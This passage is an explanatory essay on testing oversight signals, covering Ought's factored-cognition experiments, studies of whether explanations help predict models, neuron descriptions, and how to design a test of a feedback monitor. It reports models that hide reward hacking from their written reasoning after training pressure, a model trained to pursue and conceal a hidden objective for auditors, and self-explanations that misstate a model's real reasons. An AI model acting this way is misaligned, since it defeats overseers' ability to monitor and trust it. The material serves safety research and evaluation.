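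Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, averaging 4.2 steps. Judges who saw only the main claim gave a median estimate of 50 percent that it was true, for both kinds. With the arguments and the best settings Ought could find, 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones passed. The verdicts were right for 69 percent of the claims, which gives a Fano floor of 0.11 bits.

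This figure is too optimistic, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. The winning rule took roughly the lowest estimate that anyone gave for a step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23 percent, which seems an unlikely rule to choose in advance. A more ordinary rule, which required the 25th percentile of the estimates to exceed 50 percent, let nine false claims through and rejected twelve true ones. It was therefore right on 28 of 49, while coin tosses would get 24 or 25 right on average and 28 or more fairly often.

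Ought concluded that the method can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones but is "brittle", because the judges disagreed so much about individual steps. They also tended to believe what they read. The average estimate was above 50 percent for most steps, including false ones.

The comparison between shorter and longer arguments matters more for factored cognition. Ought also tested one-step versions, in which the quotes supported the main claim directly. Verdicts on those were right 65 percent of the time, so there is no good evidence that splitting the argument further helped, even though some judges of the longer versions saw more text. No judge read a whole argument at once, so the experiment also can't show how much separating the steps reduced accuracy.

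Two of the mistakes had quite different causes. In one, the judge accepted a false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The judge saw quotes calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which were consistent with the claim. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review and was hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. A perfectly rational judge who didn't see that evidence could have made the same mistake.

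Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer was glad the film had spread and that it made political statements, but not that the politics were the reason. A careful judge could have noticed this gap, but most didn't. Rebuttals had to be quotes, which couldn't show that evidence was missing. Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed. Better judges might fix this problem, but the first problem requires a better way of splitting the argument, or at least longer quotes.

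### What the failures count against

Around 2023, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to discussions of AI alignment, commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that the promised follow-up experiments had apparently never appeared. Dai asked what had happened and what it implied for schemes based on factored cognition, but nobody replied there.

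One possible answer comes from an earlier comment on *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*. The commenter argued that Ought had looked for experiments whose success would support a case for safety, rather than ones whose failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work. That was why Ought talked about very hard tasks, such as having people solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. The commenter didn't expect a small group to manage this without extra tricks, such as reusing earlier solutions or automating some of the splitting.

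If success in an experiment would make factored cognition more believable, failure has to make it less so, though failure in a very hard experiment may lower confidence only slightly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the method is workable. They expect a very hard experiment to succeed 20 percent of the time if the method is workable and 1 percent of the time if it isn't. Success would raise their confidence to about 95 percent, but failure would lower it only to about 45 percent. If an easier experiment had an 80 percent chance of success if the method is workable and a 20 percent chance if it isn't, failure would lower their confidence from 50 to 20 percent.

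The relay is closer to the hard kind, with strangers, difficult puzzles and no time to develop good habits. Goldhaber, who ran it, said in the comments on the write-up that there wasn't much to conclude, since the problems, the teams or the software could each have been at fault. The commenter's defence is weaker for the film reviews, because those arguments were short and Ought's own staff chose claims that suited the format. A weak result under these conditions should be some evidence against dividing questions this way, though probably not much, because many of the errors came from badly written claims and arguments. Mistakes by the experts contributed substantially to eight of the twelve rejections of true claims.

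Ought's own account is closer to Goldhaber's. In its 2022 *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Ought said a failed experiment had been hard to interpret. The team couldn't tell whether a simpler task would have tested the idea better or whether the idea itself didn't work. Choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right method.

It's also unclear how many of these difficulties would carry over to machines. In a 2019 talk about delegating questions to experts, Stuhlmueller, of Ought, separated difficulties specific to people, such as their differing knowledge and motives, from those that people share with machines. The relay's reading problem looks specific to people. A language model can read a ten-page document in seconds, and copies of one model can all follow the same format for notes, whereas the relay players had to invent one as they went along. But copies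 of one model are likely to share blind spots, so a vote among them may correct fewer errors than a vote among people. A machine judge, like a human one, also couldn't have known about the college graduate from those two quotes.

### Replacing the people with models

In 2019, while the human experiments were still running, Ought tried a language model in one of these roles. It trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to split up questions such as which role in *Finding Nemo* went to the actress who had played Martha Alston. The system looked up each part on Google, combined the results, and answered about 30 percent of the questions correctly. On a second set of questions, which asked for estimates such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, the model's steps matched people's only 15 percent of the time. Ought called this weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising. The *Finding Nemo* question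 also has an obvious place to split, unlike a question about climate policy, for example.

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 (Ought, 2020) and began building Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still listed factored cognition among "yet unproven approaches". By 2022, Elicit had become a research assistant that searched and summarised scientific papers, and Ought described its design as an implementation of factored cognition. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, the system could check whether the participants knew which treatment they were getting, then whether there was a placebo, and eventually whether one particular paragraph mentions a placebo, which a person can verify at a glance.

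About 10,000 people a month were using Elicit by then, and users said it saved them an hour or two a week. That is good evidence that the product was useful, but it doesn't show whether splitting the questions helped. Testing that would require a comparison with the same model answering the whole question at once. The original experiments had used people because models weren't good enough yet. Three years later models had taken over the work, but Ought described the models of 2022 as "barely capable enough to be acceptable stand-ins for crowd workers", which limited what it could learn from them.

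## Predicting and auditing a model from its explanations

In the experiments on debate and factored cognition, readers judged whether an answer was right, but readers can also try to work out how the model that gave the answer behaves. Suppose a language model decides that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason. If that explanation reflects how the model decides, a doctor who reads it should be able to predict what the model would decide about a younger but otherwise identical patient. Here the explanation is the signal, and the model's behaviour is the target. The experimenter can check the doctor's prediction by running the model on the younger patient, without knowing whether the patient is ill.

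In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the output for an altered input, such as a younger patient.

### Leaks, and the group without explanations

People can often predict a model without understanding it. If a model is right 83 percent of the time, anyone who knows the right answers can predict its output 83 percent of the time. A test of explanations therefore needs a no-signal baseline, in which readers make the same predictions without explanations. Picking cases so that the model is wrong in half of them also helps, because knowing the right answers is then no use.

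An explanation can also reveal the output. LIME, a widely used method, approximates a model's behaviour around one input with a weighted sum of a few features, and the total is roughly the model's output. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), a small program learned to predict a model's outputs from inputs paired with their LIME explanations. It was right 94 percent of the time after 16 training examples and 100 percent after 100, compared with 82 and 86 percent without explanations. The program may have learned only to add up the weights, which wouldn't help it predict the output for an input without an explanation.

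Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a less obvious leak when language models were the readers. The readers had to predict how a classifier would label texts, such as which profession it would assign to a short biography. On several datasets they scored above 70 percent knowing only the names of the classes, even though the classifier was wrong half the time. Scoring that high requires matching at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes, so the same texts probably misled both the readers and the classifier.

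The researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 0" to stop readers from solving the task themselves. They then tried a fake explanation that revealed only which label meant "surgeon", and it beat every real method. It contained nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons, but it let readers sort the biographies on their own again.

### Students predicting two classifiers

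Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first human study that guarded against all of these problems. Thirty-two students made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of model. One kind judged whether a film review was positive, and the other whether a person in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students went through four stages:

1. They studied 16 examples with the model's outputs.
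2. They predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The new inputs had no explanations attached, so the explanations couldn't leak the answers. A second, counterfactual test also had one round of predictions before the explanations and one after. The table shows the change in accuracy between rounds, in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

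| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that usually fixes the output) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (a similar known example) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
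| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on census data (p = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032). If no method worked, about one change in 20 would still be significant by chance at the usual threshold, and neither result would remain significant after a correction for 20 comparisons. The samples were also small, with about four completed tests for each method and kind of data. The 95 percent confidence interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points.

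The explanations always came in the second round, so practice could have contributed to the gains. It probably contributed little, since several methods showed no gain.

One film review shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help students predict a model's output. The model classified "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the Anchor explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The altered review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied and students could not tell from it that the output would change to negative.

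Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who gave higher ratings made better predictions. A team that only asked users whether they found explanations helpful could therefore choose a method that doesn't help them predict the model's outputs.

### Human studies from 2026

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 200 people on a task where general knowledge was no help. Each person saw a jagged curve with an extra peak or valley hidden in it, and a heatmap meant to mark its location. Participants predicted whether an "AI" would put the curve in class A (a peak) or class B (a valley). The researchers used no real model, so they knew the rule exactly and could move the heatmap off target by a chosen amount. The heatmap showed where to look but not whether there was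 a peak or a valley, so people couldn't get the answer from it alone.

People practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without feedback. They were right 69.0 percent of the time when the heatmap was in the right place, 62.5 percent when 85 percent of it was, 54.4 percent when 70 percent was, and 52.5 percent when 55 percent was. Guessing would give 50 percent. At 70 percent overlap, the heatmap still covered most of the peak or valley, so someone who already knew the rule could probably have used it. But people had to discover the rule from these misplaced heatmaps, and nobody in the 70 and 55 percent groups scored above 75 percent.

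The average of 69 percent combines people who did very well with people who stayed near chance. For that average, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.11 bits of information. If half the group had scored 90 percent and the other half 50, the bound for the higher-scoring half would be 0.53 bits. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show exactly how much they added, but the scores with badly placed heatmaps suggest that the curves alone revealed little.

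People who could predict the outputs didn't always know the rule. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps could say that the peaks and valleys were what mattered, and some people who predicted well described the wrong pattern.

For language models, the explanation is usually text that the model writes about its own answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The participants first made predictions after seeing its answer to a related question, and later after also seeing its explanation of that answer. With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A supervisor given such explanations would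 feel much more confident but wouldn't predict the model much more accurately.

Explanations seemed to help language models far more on the same task, by about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 31 for a weaker one. Part of this may come from the scoring, since the models could apparently decline to guess, and an explanation that merely led them to answer would also raise their score. On questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time. A language model's score is therefore a poor guide to how much a person would learn from the same explanation.

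### Does a model know more about itself than another model does?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used only language models as readers, on a much larger scale. They tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the largest gain possible, where A is the readers' accuracy:

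gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

For example, explanations that raise accuracy from 80 to 86 percent remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 percent.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gains were nearly as large, averaging 28 to 33 percent across the best models from each developer, compared with 30 to 36 percent for the models' own explanations. So about nine-tenths of the benefit didn't depend on access to the explained model's workings. The substitute explanations probably helped readers think through the case, which adds usable information without revealing anything new about the model. The remaining 2 to 4 percentage points are the evidence that models can report something about themselves that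 an outsider couldn't supply.

Depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

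### Descriptions of single neurons

The same kind of test can measure how well people or models understand a network's parts. A neuron in a language model has a level of activity for each token the model processes. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used models both to explain this activity and to predict it from the explanations. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the method in *Automated Interpretability*, one model is given passages with a neuron's activity on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second model uses only the description to predict the neuron's activity on each token of some text. The score depends on how closely the predictions match the real activity.

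The team did this for all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. The researchers also had contractors write and judge descriptions. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's.

A low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no describable role. The description may be bad, or the neuron may respond to several unrelated things that don't fit in one sentence. Even when a description scores highly, it only covers when the neuron is active, not what that activity does. A neuron that is active on full stops might be preparing a capital letter or counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested descriptions against neurons' activity and also by intervening on the neurons. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence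 had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind claimed.

Later work has mostly described *features* instead, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to break activity down into such patterns, finds them automatically. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its method could describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 to $8,500, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that machine-written descriptions were similar to people's. Cheap descriptions let researchers search a whole model for something suspicious. But Poché's fake explanations suggest that a language model's success at using a description doesn't prove the description explains anything.

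### Looking for a hidden objective

In a simulation test, the experimenter chooses the inputs for which the reader must predict the model's output. An auditor who suspects that a model has a bad objective is given no such inputs and must decide what to look for. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could audit a model this way in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*.

Researchers gave a model a hidden objective for auditors to find. The objective concerned *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model then exploited other flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores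 from reward models, and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three of them found it. Those three had the model's training data and its weights, which let them examine its internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, didn't find the objective.

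The successful teams used odd behaviour, features found with sparse autoencoders, and searches of the training data. Odd behaviour, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, could show that something was wrong, but it didn't by itself point to reward models. The documents about reward models' flaws supplied that link. They also made the test easier than a real audit might be, because an objective that arises by accident wouldn't come with documents describing it.

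The fourth team's failure suggests that an audit is much harder with access only to the answers. The team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure can't show which mattered more. There was also only one such team. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was this one.

The failure also doesn't show that the model's outputs contained too little information. In a follow-up, the researchers got the model to play the user instead of the assistant, and it sometimes revealed the objective. But they already knew what they were looking for, like the people in the retinal study, who did better once someone had told them which differences to look for.

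### When training changes the signal

The makers of the audited model trained it to hide its aim. Training can have a similar effect by accident. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, getting a high score by a shortcut that doesn't do the task properly. If training penalises the model for hacks that show up in its reasoning, it can avoid the penalty by giving up the hacks or by continuing them without writing about them.

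Google discovered a case of this in its own training. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's safety work on a new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, so a supervisor who counted them would have thought the problem was shrinking. But the solutions showed 26 percent more of the characteristics associated with hacking, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

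If hacks also became 26 percent more common, silent hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). By the same arithmetic, openly mentioned hacks fell by only about 10 percent, while hacking-related words fell by 61 percent. The model may have begun to describe its hacks more briefly, or stopped discussing hacks it didn't carry out.

To get a sense of how much information was lost, suppose one solution in ten is a hack and the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentions hacking. The target, whether a solution is a hack, then has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Checking whether the reasoning openly mentions hacking provides 0.38 bits when 11.2 percent of hacks are silent, but only 0.25 when 36.4 percent are. The reasoning may still contain subtler traces that a better monitor could use, so the total information in the text may have fallen by less.

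Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop, although the comparison covers only two runs. It also means that a reading test done before training can't show that the signal is still reliable afterwards.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to training pressure in about 8 percent of training episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such accident.

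## Designing a test for an AI oversight signal, with people or language models as readers

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant and wants a monitor that reads the user's reply to each answer, such as "thanks, that works" or "now it crashes on startup", and estimates whether the answer was right. The company would train the assistant on these estimates. Before building the monitor, it can have people or existing language models read the replies and guess which answers were right.

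Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, made a similar comparison with film recommendations. Crowdworkers and a language model rated 100 replies with or without the user's next message. The message changed several of the ratings, and it increased agreement among the crowdworkers when the original request was ambiguous. But the instructions told raters to use the message when judging usefulness, and there was no independent right answer to check the ratings against. The study therefore shows that the messages influenced people, but it doesn't show whether they made people more accurate. The company can measure accuracy because it can check a sample of coding answers.

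### Fix the target and the evidence

The company first has to define a right answer. Whether the code passes tests that the assistant hasn't seen is a better measure than whether the user kept it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Users kept 59 percent of the agents' code overall and 65 percent in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the final code. But the code from those sessions introduced almost four times as many security flaws per line as code that people wrote alone. Users may have kept more of it because they checked it less.

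Users' messages can't define the target either. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected or interrupted in about half of all turns. The most common type of user had a stable goal but corrected the agent in detail. Such a user might complain about code that passes every test. Praise can also mislead, since Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that users sometimes praised a chatbot for going along with a harmful request.

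Using a language model's opinion as the target is also risky. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a large and a small model revise flawed answers, with and without the user's feedback. They then looked at real conversations where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. A strong language model compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, and could call a tie. It preferred the fixed one in only 34 percent of cases for the large model and 54 percent for the small one. A company that relied on such a judge might conclude that the feedback was useless.

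Next, the company has to decide what readers will see. Lingua Franca's *Prototyping AI with Humans*, a design handbook, advises giving the person playing the system only the data that the system will have, with no browser or search engine. For the coding monitor, the main choice is between showing the user's first reply and showing the whole rest of the conversation. The rest may include the assistant admitting its mistake, which would make the readers' job much easier. If the monitor will be able to run the code, readers should be able to run it too. Context matters even for simple ratings. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), annotators agreed most about a reply's relevance when they saw the whole dialogue, but they agreed well about its usefulness when they saw only part of it.

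Some users never reply. A test that uses only conversations with a reply can't show how well the monitor would do on conversations without one, where silence may mean the answer worked or the user gave up.

### Choose the readers

The monitor's designers are easy to recruit and know what to look for. They are good readers for a pilot because they can note which messages helped them, as Cui and colleagues did with facial gestures. But other people should take the main test, because the designers may already know whether some of the answers were right, and they want the project to succeed.

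Lay people can read a scowl, but it takes a programmer to tell whether a complaint about a memory leak is serious. Programmers will also find some bugs by reading the code, which raises the no-signal baseline and leaves less for the messages to add. The comparison is fair if the monitor will also be good at reading code. Programmers still need practice with feedback, as the ophthalmologists did, because judging code from other people's complaints is a different skill from programming.

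Language models are cheap to use as readers, and the finished monitor will probably be a language model too. They don't need to resemble people in this role, because the experimenter knows which answers were right. If nothing leaked, a score above the baseline is evidence that the signal contains information, however the model achieved that score. A leak could come from the model's memory if a conversation is from a public project. A message may then help the model recall the project's later bug fixes, which the monitor won't know about when it judges new answers. To prevent this, the company should use conversations that are newer than the model's training data.

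A model may also miss the same errors as the assistant it is judging. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had their larger model choose between two revisions by the smaller one, only one of which had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time for errors it could fix without feedback, and 72.2 percent of the time for errors it needed feedback to fix. Including a reader from a different developer is therefore worthwhile.

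The prompt also affects the score. Baumann and colleagues tested several combinations of model and prompt against human experts' labels, then used the best one on the whole dataset. The company should choose its prompt on one set of conversations and run the test on another, since the best score among many prompts will be partly due to luck. It should also record the prompt and the model version so that it can repeat the test. Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*, reviewed 153 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Of the 146 that prompted a language model, 59 didn't publish their prompts.

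### Add control arms and blind the readers

In the no-signal arm, readers see the user's request and the assistant's answer. In the main arm, they also see the user's messages. The difference in accuracy between the arms shows how much the messages help readers who already have the request and the answer.

Scoring can favour one arm of a test. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models the feedback from real conversations, the share of problems fixed rose from 70 to 89 percent for the large model and from 26 to 53 percent for the small one. But the judge, another model, counted a problem as fixed if the revision addressed the feedback, which only the models in the feedback arm had seen. On real conversations, the judge agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

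The results are more reliable for answers into which the researchers had inserted a known error. For these answers, the judge agreed well with people (0.81), and the fix rate rose from 86 to 96 percent for the large model and from 43 to 78 percent for the small one. However, the feedback came from a model that had been shown the error, so it may have been more helpful than a real user's.

Messages can also raise scores without revealing anything about the answer, because readers with more text may study the code for longer. A shuffled-signal arm measures this effect by giving readers messages from another conversation. Readers would notice if random swaps put a complaint about a web page under an answer about databases, so the company should swap messages only between similar requests and remove names that don't match. It must choose the swaps without looking at which answers were right.

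The company should assign answers to arms at random and tell every reader that half of the answers are right. It shouldn't say that some messages are swapped or which arm it hopes will win. A language model should get each answer in a new conversation, with a prompt that doesn't mention the hypothesis. No person should judge the same answer twice, because the first guess would influence the second. To check that people are paying attention, the company can add a few items with obvious answers and leave them out of the score. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used such items.

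### Plan the sample and set the decision rule

The numbers for the company's test are invented. Half of the answers are right, and each arm has 200 answers that appear in no other arm. Suppose the true accuracy is 58 percent without the messages. If the messages raise it to 71 percent, a test of this size has a 78 percent chance of finding a significant difference. If they raise it to 68 percent, the chance is only 55 percent, and the company would need about 360 answers per arm for an 80 percent chance.

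The company also decides in advance that a gain of less than five points wouldn't be worth the cost of a monitor. It writes down this rule:

1. Build the monitor if the 95 percent intervals for the gains over the no-signal and shuffled arms both lie above zero.
2. Drop the idea, for this kind of reader, if the whole interval for the gain over the no-signal arm lies below five points.
3. Otherwise, run a new test with more answers.

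With 200 answers per arm, the second outcome is very unlikely. The interval extends nine or ten points on either side of the result, so it would lie entirely below five points only if readers did at least four points worse with the messages than without them. A test of this size can therefore hardly ever justify dropping the monitor, though it can justify building it. If the messages were useless, the company would need about 1,500 answers per arm for an 80 percent chance of reaching the second outcome.

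Setting the rule in advance stops the company from picking a favourable one afterwards, which was the problem with Ought's film-review results. The third outcome needs a new test because a company that kept adding answers until the interval was entirely above zero would have too many chances to succeed by luck.

### Calculate the result

| Arm | Right | Accuracy | Fano floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer only | 116 of 200 | 58% | 0.02 bits |
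| With another user's messages | 120 of 200 | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| With the user's own messages | 142 of 200 | 71% | 0.13 bits |

The messages raise accuracy by 13 percentage points. The uncertainty comes from both arms:

standard error = √(0.58 × 0.42/200 + 0.71 × 0.29/200) = 0.047

95% interval = 0.13 ± 1.96 × 0.047, or about 4 to 22 points

The gain over the shuffled arm is 11 points, with an interval of about 2 to 20. Both intervals are above zero, which meets the rule for building the monitor, but the gain could still be below the five points the company wanted.

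The calculation treats the readings as independent. If ten people in each arm judged 20 answers each, and their true accuracies varied with a standard deviation of ten points, the interval would widen to roughly 0 to 26. Having every reader judge some answers in each arm would largely cancel the differences between readers.

At 71 percent accuracy, the floor is 1 − h(0.29) = 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 bits. At about 65 percent, the low end of the range for this arm, it is 0.06 bits.

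Subtracting one floor from the other (0.13 − 0.02 = 0.11 bits) doesn't give a floor on the information the messages add, because the request and answer could contain more than 0.02 bits. A perfect programmer might be able to tell from the code alone whether it would pass the tests. The request and answer would then contain the full bit, and the messages would add no information, even though they helped these readers.

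The 13-point gain is still good evidence that the messages add usable information for readers like these. To express the gain in bits, the company could ask readers for probabilities and compare their average surprise with and without the messages. If this fell from 0.99 bits without the messages to 0.90 with them, the estimated gain in usable information would be 0.09 bits. The two figures can be subtracted because each measures how well the readers did and isn't a bound on something unknown. To get a lower bound on the information in the messages alone, the company could add a group of readers who see only the messages. If they were right 65 percent of the time, the messages would contain at least 0.07 bits.

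### Compare people with language models

If people and a language model both do better with the messages, the monitor has a good chance of working. The company should then check which answers the readers got right. If they succeeded only where the user reported a crash, the monitor will be good at catching crashes but may miss less obvious errors.

If the people succeed and the language model fails, the signal contains the information, and the model needs a better prompt or training. Liu and colleagues found such a gap on the simpler task of noticing feedback. Two people agreed substantially on which messages contained feedback (kappa 0.70), but GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, identified only 36 percent of those messages in full conversations. The people may also have relied on knowledge that the monitor will lack. For example, a programmer on the same project would know that "great,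 another rewrite" was sarcastic.

If only the language model succeeds, the company should look for leaks, especially public code that the model has memorized. If there are none, the messages contain information that people missed, as the retinal photographs did. The monitor may then work, but supervisors can't check its verdicts by reading the same messages. They would have to run tests on a sample of the answers.

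If both fail, the company can't conclude that the messages are uninformative. If accuracy rises only from 58 to 60 percent, for example, the interval for the gain is about −8 to 12 points, so a useful gain is still possible. Before giving up on the messages, the company should train the readers or a small model.

### Repeat the test after training

Once the company uses the monitor's verdicts to train the assistant, the messages may become less informative, as the written reasoning did in Google's accidental training run. The assistant could learn to sound so confident that users thank it before they run the code. Good and bad answers would then draw similar replies. The company should repeat the test with new conversations, again chosen so that half of the answers are right.

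Detecting a decline takes far more data than the first test did. Suppose accuracy after training is 57 percent without the messages and 62 percent with them. The gain from the messages has fallen from 13 points to 5, but with 200 answers per arm, the interval for that eight-point fall runs from about −5 to 21 points, so the messages might have lost most of their value or none of it. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of that size, the company would need roughly 1,100 answers in each of the two arms, both before and after training.

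A language model is the practical reader for so many answers. The company can use the same version and prompt each time, so a change in the gain can't come from a change of readers. If the gain falls, the information may be gone, or users may be expressing it in ways this model misses. Repeating the test with human readers or a newly trained model could help distinguish these two explanations.

### When to build a small model instead

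Training a small model on the messages tests more directly than using stand-in readers whether a machine can learn from them. But it needs more labelled answers, so the choice depends largely on how much each label costs.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programmer charges $60 an hour and takes five minutes per answer. The 600 readings in the three arms then cost $3,000. A small model needs 2,000 labelled answers, 1,400 more than the stand-in test, plus $800 of engineering and computing. The model is cheaper if

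$800 + 1,400 × (cost of a label) < $3,000

The break-even point is about $1.60 per label. If the company already has automatic tests for most requests, a label costs a few cents, and the company should build the model. If an expert has to spend 20 minutes checking each answer, the extra labels cost $28,000, and the company should pay people to read the messages instead.

For shorter texts, people are much cheaper. The crowdworkers in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* took about 25 seconds to compare two chatbot replies and earned about $23 an hour, or 16 cents per judgement. In *MINT* (2023), people took an average of 96 seconds to write feedback on a model's work, which the researchers priced at $90 per 100 turns. At either rate, 600 readings would cost less than the $800 needed to build the small model, whatever the labels cost.

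An existing language model could probably do the 600 readings for a few dollars, so it makes sense to try one first. If it succeeds without a leak, the company has evidence that the messages are informative and needs people only to find out whether supervisors can read them too. If it fails, the next step depends on the cost of labels.

A small model can be useful without high accuracy. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, classifiers of users' implicit feedback weren't very accurate but still helped improve a chatbot's replies. But if a small model fails, it's hard to tell why, whereas human readers can explain what they looked for.

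### Replacing the assistant or its users

If the assistant doesn't exist yet, someone has to play it to produce conversations to read. Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *On LLM Wizards*, used GPT-4 for this. In their main scenario, it played a chatbot that encourages people to buy electric cars. They first had it hold 131 conversations with another copy of GPT-4, checked these automatically for toxic, repetitive or confusing messages, and chose the settings that worked best. Then 56 people talked to it.

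The conversations between the two copies were a limited guide to what happened with people. The wizard repeated itself more with the other copy than with people. Two experts who read a sample of the conversations found problems the automatic checks had missed. The wizard kept pushing after people said they were reluctant, and it assumed they could afford the car and charge it at home.

Fang and colleagues intended the wizard to draw out people's reactions, not to become the finished product. Nilgar, Van Laerhoven and Kinoti (2025) have since built language-model wizards into *SRWToolkit*, a toolkit for designing on-screen robot characters. Their trial with 11 people measured how much the participants liked the toolkit but did not measure how closely the wizards matched a planned robot.

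Pang and colleagues ask whether a human wizard still has advantages over an automated prototype now that language models have made prototypes so easy to build, and they leave the question open. For a coding assistant, the prototype seems better because it makes the kinds of mistakes a machine makes and responds as fast as one. A human wizard is still useful when no model can do the job, or when the team wants to know what someone can work out from a very restricted signal.

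Replacing the users is riskier than replacing the reader. The company can check a reader's guesses against the right answers, but simulated users write the messages being tested. If they complain more clearly than real users do, readers will score well on a signal that the monitor won't receive.

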